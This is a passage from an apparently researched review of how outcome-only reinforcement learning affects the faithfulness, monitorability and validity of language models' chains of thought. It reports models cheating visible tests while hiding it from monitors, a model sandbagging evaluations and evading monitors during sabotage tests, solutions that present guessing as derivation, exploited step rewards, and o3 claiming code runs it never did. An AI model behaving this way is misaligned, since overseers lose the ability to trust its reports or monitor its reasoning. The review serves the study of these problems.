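Several earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', had reported that monitorability rises early in RLVR and then levels off or declines. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju examined when this happens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Unlike the models in the ReasoningGym experiments, both had already learned to write long chains of thought.

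Their main test also uses hints. A separate model reads each chain of thought and judges whether the hint influenced the answer, and the score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of influenced responses that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of uninfluenced ones that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the first group and clears 75% of the second scores 0.6. One that flags everything scores 0.

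The table shows the rise in this score, averaged over the two models and several kinds of test question. The early figure is the highest score in the first 300 training steps minus the starting score. The late figure is the change from that early peak during the next 500 steps.

| Training data, from Xiong and colleagues | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
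| All four domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Picking the highest of several noisy scores makes some early gain likely by chance, so the differences between rows are more informative than the fact that all the early gains are positive. The science data helped least, and on Qwen3-4B it clearly lowered monitorability on code questions. Training on instruction following, where a program can check whether a response obeys the stated constraints, helped most. With 600 steps on the other domains followed by 600 steps on instruction following, the peak score was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the R1 distillation. With 800 steps on the other domains alone, the peaks were 0.54 and 0.42. The combined run was longer, which may account for some of the difference.

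Training that improved problem-solving did not always improve monitorability. When the R1 distillation was trained on mathematics, raising the limit on response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved performance but lowered the average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29. The difficulty of the training problems had a larger effect. The average score was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, which the model usually failed. The researchers suspect that the model solved too few of the hard problems to develop a consistent way of reasoning.

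They also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. In the more monitorable versions, the reasoning and the answer both attended more to the prompt, but the answer often attended less to the reasoning. This could be a problem for the hint test, because the hint is in the prompt. A model could score well by discussing the hint in its reasoning, yet still take its answer straight from the prompt.

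To check whether the hint score reflects dependence on reasoning, Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and measured whether the answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, this measure tracked the hint score on most tasks. For the R1 distillation, the two measures agreed on mathematics but less consistently on other tasks. The hint score therefore seems to capture something about dependence on reasoning in Qwen3-4B, and less clearly in the R1 distillation.

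### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty argue that reinforcement learning makes reasoning less decorative. They tested 16 released models by removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time. The necessity of a model's steps is the share of removals that changed its answer. They also showed the model single sentences and recorded how often one was enough to recover the answer. This second figure has nearly the opposite meaning to sufficiency in the ReasoningGym study, since a high value here suggests that most of the chain is redundant. The combined score is

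$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{single-step sufficiency})$$

Each cell below gives necessity, then single-step sufficiency. The sentiment task is to classify a film review as positive or negative.

| Model, from Basu and Chakraborty | Sentiment | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88% / 2% | 88% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 40% / 44% | 91% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% / 97% | 4% / 93% |
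| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% / 98% | 9% / 80% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1% / 97% | 16% / 83% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6% / 68% | 89% / 11% |

Basu and Chakraborty group o4-mini and the R1 models as RL-trained, and conclude that this kind of training makes the steps matter, rather than just the production of thinking tokens. The grouping is doubtful. They classed Grok-4 as not RL-trained because of how it behaved in the test, but xAI has not disclosed how it trained the model's reasoning mode. The R1 models with 32 and 70 billion parameters are distillations, so they learned by imitation. Nemotron-Ultra is in the other group, yet its steps matter about as much in mathematics as those of the R1 models.

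The figures for o4-mini are also hard to believe as they stand. A film review has only two possible labels, so guessing from a single sentence should recover the original answer about half the time. o4-mini's rate of 2% suggests that it often gave no usable answer when shown an incomplete chain. If so, this would also inflate its necessity score.

Low necessity could also mean that the chain supports its answer in several independent ways. Two complete routes to the answer would be enough to bring necessity down to zero, because removing any one step leaves the other route intact. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4, arguing that with $k$ independent routes, necessity is at most $1/k$, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply an absurd 1,000 routes or more. But the inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, so their argument doesn't show that GPT-5.4's reasoning is decorative,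 though it may well be.

Basu and Chakraborty's study compares finished models, so it can't show what RLVR did to any of them. They cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which RLVR lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Yu and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning, while Xiong and colleagues mainly tested whether the reasoning reveals a hint. The same model could get worse on one measure and better on the other. Other researchers use "faithful" in different senses. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) studies small reasoning models that answer questions from supplied documents, and counts a step as unfaithful if it isn't true to those documents. GRPO made such steps more common in chains that reached the correct answer.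 *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tests whether the reasoning and the answer agree in models that take images as input, and finds that this agreement generally declined with reinforcement learning. A chain could produce the answer and still fail either of these tests, or pass both without producing it.

The two studies also used different baselines. Chua and Evans compared reasoning models with chat models, which developers had usually trained to score well on a reward model. Yu and colleagues compared each model with itself before RLVR. An outcome-only reward could harm disclosure less than a preference reward does and still weaken the link between reasoning and answer.

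The results may also differ because the models had different skills before RLVR. The small models in the ReasoningGym experiments had never learned to write long reasoning, and the causal importance of their reasoning often fell. The models that Xiong and colleagues trained had already learned to do so, and their monitorability usually rose at first. The experiment with worked solutions supports this explanation, because supervised examples alone were enough to turn a decline during RLVR into a rise.

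Whether a model needs written reasoning also depends on the task. Basu and Chakraborty tested this with artificial film reviews. When a review contained a single cue, removing a step of the reasoning changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time. When it contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, the answer changed 35% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 8% to 28%. Each model was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the task.

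Harder tasks don't always make reasoning more transparent. Xiong and colleagues found lower monitorability on larger logic puzzles and harder science questions. They suggest that when a model can't work out the answer, it may rely on a hint without mentioning it. Written reasoning is most likely to produce the answer when a task is hard enough that the model needs to reason in writing, but not too hard for it to solve.

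### Rewards for faithful reasoning

Since an outcome-only reward gives no direct credit for faithful reasoning, several teams have added a term that does. Yu and colleagues added one of their two measures to the score for a correct answer:

$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

With a weight of 1, either term improved the reasoning without lowering final accuracy. Rewarding one measure generally also raised the other. A model could raise its sufficiency score just by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the chains after removing paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. The added terms did not reliably help on tasks the model could hardly ever solve, because the terms give no information about how to solve those tasks.

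Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried a similar idea and found no benefit. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Its reward was

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

where $d$ is 1 if the full reasoning leads to a different decision from the same reasoning cut off partway, and 0 otherwise. With only two possible decisions, a correct response earns the bonus only if the model would have decided wrongly at the cut.

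The bonus did not increase the dependence it was meant to reward. The overall quality of the decisions was measured by an F1 score that gives speaking and silence equal weight. The score was 0.549 with the bonus, 0.520 with a reward for correctness alone and 0.536 before training. Runs with the same reward but different random seeds varied by more than these differences.

The reward did not control for the disruption caused by cutting the reasoning. When Mendi and Bent replaced the missing reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, even more decisions changed than when they only cut it. This model tends to speak almost every time it lacks its normal reasoning, so any disturbance makes it more likely to speak. A model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a block of reasoning, whatever the block contained. The content did have a modest effect, since keeping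 the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to those made with the full chain than filler alone did. A better reward would be based only on that difference.

Even a better reward might have failed in this setting. Reinforcement learning for correctness alone didn't improve the decisions either, partly because all eight responses in a group often made the same choice, which left GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. Yu and colleagues' causal-importance reward has no filler control either, but it also raised sufficiency. A separate model judges sufficiency from the content of the chain, so dependence on the format alone can't explain that gain.

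Basu and Chakraborty also tried rewarding a model when removing a step changed its answer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only 200 problems and compared average reward instead of how much the answers depended on the steps after training, so their results provide little evidence about faithfulness.

Anwar and colleagues use a separate training stage with no reward for correctness and no monitor. The model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for a prompt $x$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for each pair depends on how much more likely the output is after its own chain than after an average chain from the group:

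$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{P_{ii}}{\left(P_{i1}+\dots+P_{in}\right)/n}$$

Here $P_{ik}$ is the probability the model assigns to output $o_i$ after chain $z_k$, and $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of seven others. The average over the eight chains is 0.2, so the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.2)$, or about 1.5. If the answer has probability 0.9 after every chain, the reward is 0, because the choice of chain makes no difference. The method concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalizes changes to the outputs that follow a given chain, so that the model can't easily give its words a private meaning.

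One experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had learned to pass the visible tests for programming problems by cheating, while concealing this from a monitor. Hidden tests showed which solutions were genuine.

| Training stage, from Anwar and colleagues | Cheating solutions | Genuine solutions | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
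| Reward for informative chains | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for longer chains only | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The last row is an important control because its chains were about as long as the informative ones, yet the monitor still missed nearly all the cheating. The new stage also made the model cheat far less, although the reward did not explicitly target cheating. Anwar and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model writing more of the kinds of chains of thought that it already followed with correct code.

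They also trained a 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1 whose reasoning had not been deliberately damaged. After training, a monitor that read part of the model's reasoning better predicted whether its responses to harmful requests from HarmBench would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, while the reasoning became slightly shorter.

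These results are better evidence for monitorability than for faithfulness. Truncation tests on the safety benchmarks showed no increase in the reasoning's causal influence on the answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the share of chains with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to between 43.4% and 45.5%, well within the margin of error. But causal influence rose in the cheating experiment and in one where a customer-support model had learned to conceal product defects. The deliberately damaged models had been trained with monitor pressure, rewards for brevity or misleading documents, so the method has not yet been shown to repair the effects of an outcome-only reward alone.

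Other proposals grade the individual reasoning steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* penalizes steps that are unfaithful to the source documents, and its method, FaithRL, did better than the alternatives on questions about supplied texts. *FaithRL* (2026) presents a different method with the same name. It reinforces only the steps that the evidence supports when a response succeeds, and concentrates the penalty on unsupported steps when a response fails, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. It also balances answering against refusing based on what the model could do at the start of training.

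The simplest fix is to reward the model only if its answer is correct and its reasoning supports that answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* tested this on vision-language models. It helped keep the reasoning and the answer consistent, but training could still collapse onto shortcuts. The paper concludes that the starting model must already be able to tell valid signals from invalid ones.

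### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths", so a difference in response length is unlikely to explain the decline.

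OpenAI doesn't attribute the decline to outcome-only reward in its summary of the findings, and comparing two finished models couldn't isolate that cause. The company changed its alignment methods for Astra, including the mix of pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning. A more capable model may also need less written reasoning for the same task, which would give a monitor less to read regardless of how the model was rewarded.

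The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it usually does. In OpenAI's other alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Anwar and colleagues similarly describe Google's Gemini 4 Argon as generally writing out its reasoning but able to suppress information when told to.

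## Correct answers reached by invalid steps

A chain of thought can produce a model's answer and still be a bad argument for it. Suppose a problem asks for the smaller of two consecutive positive whole numbers whose product is 1,332, and a model writes:

1. Call the smaller number $x$, so $x(x+1) = 1332$.
2. Rearranging gives $x^2 + x + 1332 = 0$.
3. The discriminant is $1 - 4 \times 1332 = -5327$.
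4. Therefore $x = 36$.

The answer is right, since 36 × 37 is 1,332, but step 2 has a sign error. The resulting equation has no real solution, because the discriminant in step 3 is negative, so step 4 doesn't follow from the earlier steps. With the right sign, the discriminant is 5,329, or 73², and $x$ is $(-1+73)/2 = 36$. An outcome-only reward gives both derivations a score of 1, so training reinforces the sign error and the unsupported step 4 as strongly as the sound steps.

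Reasoning is valid if its steps support the answer, and faithful if they produced it. A model that remembers that the answer is 36 and then writes out a correct derivation has given valid but unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning can also be faithful but invalid. Asked for the sum of the first 50 odd numbers, a model might notice that 1, 1 + 3 and 1 + 3 + 5 are all squares and conclude that the answer is 50², or 2,500. The pattern led the model to the right answer, but three cases don't prove that it continues. Cutting or editing the reasoning tests whether it is faithful, whereas testing validity requires a grader who can follow the mathematics.

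### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) call jumps like step 4 "miracle steps" in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by rewarding only correct final answers, then collected four responses to each of 170 problems, mostly from competitions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways flawed work can reach a correct answer. Four doctoral students with training in advanced mathematics then read the solutions, decided which were flawed, and either assigned each flaw to a category or described a new one. The students could use search engines and language models, and they discarded problems that were too difficult for them.

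| Flaw, from Mang and colleagues | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Checks $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for every $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | Goes from confused work straight to the right expression | 21 |
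| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

These flaws aren't equally serious. A student might lose one mark for forgetting to rule out zero, while a miracle step leaves the answer unsupported. Some of the coincidences are elaborate. In one problem, the model had to work out where a point had started from its position after six rounds of three moves each. The model mistook each move for a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. Any two consecutive rounds brought the point back to where it was before them, so undoing two rounds gave the same correct coordinates as undoing all six.

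To find the source of miracle steps, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. (AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.) It included the right answer for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorized many of the answers during pretraining, which would fit the contamination that Tu and colleagues found in another Qwen model. Mang's team acknowledges that the evidence is a correlation and that the model may also have used features of a problem to narrow down the answers.

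Larger models of the time had the same weakness to a lesser degree. The researchers gave four leading models, all since replaced by their developers, one attempt at each of 32 questions on which the small model had reached correct answers only through flawed reasoning. Annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25, although o4-mini's explanations were sometimes too short to judge properly.

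### Whether training weeds out flawed solutions

Equal credit for every correct answer doesn't necessarily make flawed reasoning more common. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR favours sound reasoning because it succeeds more often. Let $s$ be the share of responses with sound reasoning, $p_s$ the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and $p_f$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. Subtracting the average reward gives these expected advantages:

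$$A_{\text{sound}} = (1-s)(p_s - p_f), \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -s\,(p_s - p_f)$$

Suppose 30% of responses use sound reasoning and the rest use flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning reaches the correct answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning 20% of the time. If correct answers receive a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, the average reward is 0.41. When this average is subtracted from each reward, a flawed response with a correct answer receives +0.59, but flawed responses average −0.21 and sound ones +0.49.

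The argument works only if $p_s$ is clearly larger than $p_f$. When a model remembers the answer, a broken derivation succeeds about as often as a good one, so the reward no longer encourages sound reasoning. A shortcut can even do better than a proof if the proof is so long that the model tends to make a mistake or run out of tokens. The reward favours whichever method succeeds most often on the training problems.

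In *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model checked responses with correct final answers from three models that had not yet gone through the paper's training. It found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of these responses. The flawed share was highest on problems a model rarely solved and much lower on those it usually solved, which suggested that flaws would become less common as a model improved.

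In an actual training run with an outcome-only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers reached by invalid steps stayed at around 30%. The sorted problems were a poor substitute for stages of training because they differed in difficulty.

This result is compatible with part of what Wen and colleagues claim. If accuracy doubles and 30% of correct answers still rest on flawed steps, the model produces twice as many sound solutions, but also twice as many flawed ones that earn full reward. Training has then made sound reasoning more common, but a correct answer is no stronger evidence of it than before.

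Rewarding flawed solutions that reach the correct answer also seems to help at first. When Ding and colleagues gave these solutions the same score as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly early in training but ended with a higher score on AIME 2024. A weak model produces few sound solutions to hard problems, so many of its early rewards come from flawed ones. Once it can solve the problems properly, rewarding flawed solutions weakens the incentive to produce sound ones.

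### Searching for an answer that fits

Models sometimes find a correct answer by search and present it as a derivation. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited eleven models on difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as "hacked" if it reached the right answer but used guessing, recall or search in place of the step that the problem was meant to test.

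In one case, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage matched, and stopped. The 81% figure does rule out the carbonate (87% thallium) and the nitrate (77%), but the model never calculated either percentage. In another case, a model trying to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope gave up on the analysis, wrote that it remembered the curve as a parabola, and then added a two-line justification.

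Some solutions that they call hacked are valid. Their main mathematical example asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until the product matched. Since a number has only one factorization into primes, the match proves the answer. The model avoided the intended number theory, which matters if the aim is to test that skill, but the result is still reliable.

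As a reference for the audit, 21 specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions. Only one specialist labelled each solution, so the labels can't be used to measure how often specialists would disagree. A panel of three language models then judged 3,528 solutions, and no model judged its own work. The panel flagged 28.3% of the solutions to competition problems, 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2.2% of those to easy textbook problems.

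The panel flagged 8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct answers, 11% of Kimi K3's, 21% of GPT-5.5's, 24% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 44% of GPT-4.1's. Measured against the specialists' judgments, the panel missed 39% of the hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones, so Ren and colleagues treat its figures as lower bounds. A separate correction for how they had chosen the 300 solutions also raised an earlier judge's estimates for three of the stronger models.

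When told to, the models could often withhold answers that relied on guesses. In another test, three of them had to name their method in advance, label each important step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any of those steps was a guess. The flagged share fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of problems with a correct and unflagged solution fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, though the models also lost some honest solutions.

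Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning causes this behaviour, because an outcome-only reward favours guessing over giving up and scores a derived answer the same as one found by search. They suggest testing this with a controlled training experiment. Their comparisons between models are hard to interpret as evidence either way. GPT-4.1, which has no extended reasoning mode, had the highest rate, but it was also the weakest model, which could itself explain more guessing. Successive GPT and Gemini versions were flagged less often, while Claude Opus's rate fell from 50% in version 4.5 to 20% in 4.7, then rose to 35% in 4.8.

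### From outcome reward to process reward

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems. Feedback on final answers alone gave about the same final-answer accuracy and needed less labelling. But getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on steps or a learned reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct final answers, their best methods cut the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous best of 14.0%.

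In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a reward model on human labels for about 800,000 individual steps in solutions to competition maths problems. When this reward model selected the best of many attempts, the selected answer was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The researchers didn't use it to train the model that wrote the solutions.

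Mang and colleagues train the solver on a grader's marks instead of the outcome-only reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a marking scheme for each problem, which awards up to ten points for things such as checking a domain or linking one step to the next. A 4-billion-parameter grader then marks each solution against its scheme.

With up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model trained with outcome-only rewards found at least one solution that Gemini judged sound for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the model trained with rubric rewards. In a wider set of responses, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because fuller derivations give more chances for slips.

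The annotators' labels show a smaller benefit. They found flawed reasoning in 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) after outcome-only training and in 153 of 457 (33%) after rubric training. The rubric-trained model wrote more solutions with sound reasoning but about as many flawed ones. The count of miracle steps also excludes any response that Gemini gave full marks, and a model trained to earn high marks may have more of its remaining flaws in those responses.

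### FAPO's shifting penalty

FAPO is designed to keep the early benefit of flawed solutions without the later harm. A sound solution gets a reward of 1, a flawed solution with the right answer gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −1. The ternary reward uses the same three values but gives 0 to "I don't know" instead of to a flawed solution.

In a group with one sound solution, two flawed ones and five wrong answers, the average reward is −0.5, so each flawed solution gets +0.5 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Later in training, a group might have five sound solutions, two flawed ones and one wrong answer, so the average is +0.5 and each flawed solution gets −0.5. The sign changes when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, so the developer doesn't have to choose when to start penalizing flawed solutions.

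The table compares outcome-only training with FAPO for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers.

| Benchmark, from Ding and colleagues | Accuracy | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% |

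The Qwen3 model that labelled the grader's training data also judged the solutions for the last column, so the flawed shares may look better than they should. A manual check found a difference in the same direction, but it covered only 20 correct answers per model on each benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the human reviewers found 10 flawed solutions after outcome-only training and 7 after FAPO. Flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer more easily on that benchmark because a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

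Ding and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model scored higher the sooner flawed solutions lost their positive advantage in training. It scored 32.1 with outcome-only training, 34.6 when sound solutions first had to be twice as common as wrong answers, 36.8 when they had to be equally common, and 39.6 when they had to be only half as common. Flawed solutions may help the model learn at first, but apparently only for a short time.

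### Checking steps against evidence

A grader can check answers to factual questions more directly, by comparing each sentence with a source document. Li and Ng (2025) based a reward on this check in *The Hallucination Dilemma* (later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*). They also gave three theoretical reasons why rewarding only correct answers might encourage false statements.

The first is that rare successes make a noisy training signal. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, most attempts produce no signal and a few produce a large one. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the ratio of the signal's standard deviation to its average is

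$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is about 10 when $p$ is 1%. The paper calls the variance extremely high for small $p$, but that is true only relative to the average. In absolute terms, the variance is $p(1-p)$ times a constant, and it shrinks as successes become rarer.

Their second reason is that a model has to keep trying unlikely outputs to find correct ones, and more random outputs include more false ones. The proof assumes that the model keeps exploring, but an outcome-only reward doesn't force it to. The third reason is that a model gets no signal to change if it always gives the same wrong answer. Together these results explain why learning from rare successes can be unstable or stall, but they don't show that training makes false steps more common.

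In Li and Ng's method, FSPO, a small checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the answer. It also reverses the sign of the advantage for some sentences. A contradicted sentence in a response with an advantage of +0.75 gets −0.75, and a supported sentence in a response with an advantage of −0.25 gets +0.25.

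Training Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems raised its accuracy at telling true answers from false ones on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, from 48% to 83%. It also did better than the same model trained with ordinary GRPO. But FSPO rewards sentences that are true and supported by the passages even if they don't help answer the question, and even in a failed response, so a model could earn reward by reciting relevant-looking facts.

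*FaithRL* is partly a response to this problem. It counts a step as supported only if the step draws on the specific evidence needed for the question. Such steps earn nothing in a failed response, so padding a wrong answer with true statements brings no gain. The reward for the final answer depends on the shares of correct and wrong answers that the model started with, $x_0$ and $y_0$: a correct answer earns $y_0$, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-x_0$. On an answerable question, attempting an answer then pays when the chance of being right is above

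$$\frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}$$

For a model that starts with 54% right and 33% wrong, as Llama did on the training benchmark, the threshold is about 62%.

The next table shows averages over three benchmarks that require a model to combine facts from several documents. Some questions lack a necessary document, and a model is marked correct for declining to answer them. TruthRL is Wei and colleagues' ternary reward.

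| Training, from *FaithRL* | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% / 30.4% | 67.8% / 16.2% |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 80.7% / 16.1% | 82.8% / 14.4% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% / 13.1% | 82.2% / 9.3% |
| FSPO | 73.0% / 11.8% | 66.0% / 18.3% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% / 9.8% | 82.4% / 7.3% |

FSPO did worse than ordinary GRPO on Qwen by both measures. The developers of a competing method did this rerun, but it at least shows that the gains from checking steps don't automatically carry over to a new set of questions.

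FaithRL's advantage over GRPO comes mostly from how it scores the final answer. For Qwen, this scoring alone cut wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%. FaithRL's check of the reasoning steps, used alone, cut them only to 12.0% and lowered the share of correct answers by five points. The step check had a clearer effect on the reasoning. The share of supported steps rose from 51% to 83% over a full FaithRL run but hardly changed under GRPO or TruthRL.

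Even a large reward for correct steps may not teach a skill that transfers. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model from scratch on artificial stories about people and objects, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. In a deductive task, the model followed events forward to work out facts such as who ended up with a red ball. In an abductive task, it worked backward to recover a missing event. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earned 0.2, a matching chain of steps added 0.8, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

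Deductive ability still improved on story types that the reinforcement learning had not covered, but abductive ability on them fell below its level before reinforcement learning. The drop was statistically significant in 6 of the 10 training mixtures tested. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the steps were also right, and they allowed up to 128 attempts, so bad luck on a single try doesn't explain the loss. Four-fifths of the reward depended on the steps, so the coverage of the training problems seems to have mattered more here than the lack of a process reward.

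### Errors and loopholes in the step grader

A program can compare two final answers almost without error, but no check of a written argument is as reliable. Small models used as graders tend to flag too many solutions as flawed. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model behind FAPO's grader caught 98% of the flawed solutions in a test set, but only 69% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. It flagged some for things like unsimplified fractions. After training, 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, but it caught 91% of the flawed solutions instead of 98%.

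The rubric grader gave full marks to some flawed solutions, which made up 17.6% of those with full marks. Gemini, which Mang and colleagues used to evaluate the trained models, was too strict overall: annotators found that 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged were sound. It passed only about 3% of flawed solutions, but over 1,024 attempts at a problem, that is enough for some to pass. The scores for sound solutions on AIME 2024 are therefore probably too high for both rewards.

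A grader may also be unable to redo the work it judges. In the science audit, one model wrote that it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime, and the automatic judge accepted this. A specialist did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1,867.

Checking each step for errors would miss many of the shortcuts in that audit, since a search can be free of errors. Ren and colleagues tried an ordinary step checker on 226 correct solutions. It found no error in 15% of the hacked ones and flagged 53% of the clean ones for small slips. A reward based on it would often have penalized the better solution.

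The extra computation is modest by comparison. FAPO lengthened training by less than 20%, although for the 7-billion-parameter model the grader's output was almost three times as long, in tokens, as the solutions it checked. FaithRL used 13.7% more GPU time than GRPO. But FaithRL requires knowing which documents contain the evidence for each question, and the rubric method excludes problems that Gemini gets wrong. Both requirements are hardest to meet on problems at the limit of what models can do, where the audit found the most shortcuts.

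A model can also learn to exploit a reward meant to improve its reasoning. Ding and colleagues tried rewarding a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about. Its accuracy rose at first and then stalled, and its solutions came to contain many of the unexplained jumps that the reward was supposed to remove. FAPO's coarser penalty, which depends only on whether a solution contains a flaw, did not have this effect in their experiments.

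## False accounts of what the model did

In the science audit, the model that claimed to have exhaustively checked a supposed prime described work it never did, or at least never did properly. A reward based only on the final answer gives a response the same score whether such a description is true or false. These descriptions matter most when a model works as an agent, because a person who hands over a long task may read only the final report. Many of the false ones are confabulations, a term for plausible but false accounts, whether or not the model intended to deceive.

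### Transluce's tests of o3

The best-known examples come from an early version of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI has since replaced. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published them in April 2025 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. Its researchers tested the model without giving it any way to run code. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 produced a long one and said it had tested the number. When asked for details, it claimed to have used a Python mathematics library and displayed the program's supposed output, with timings.

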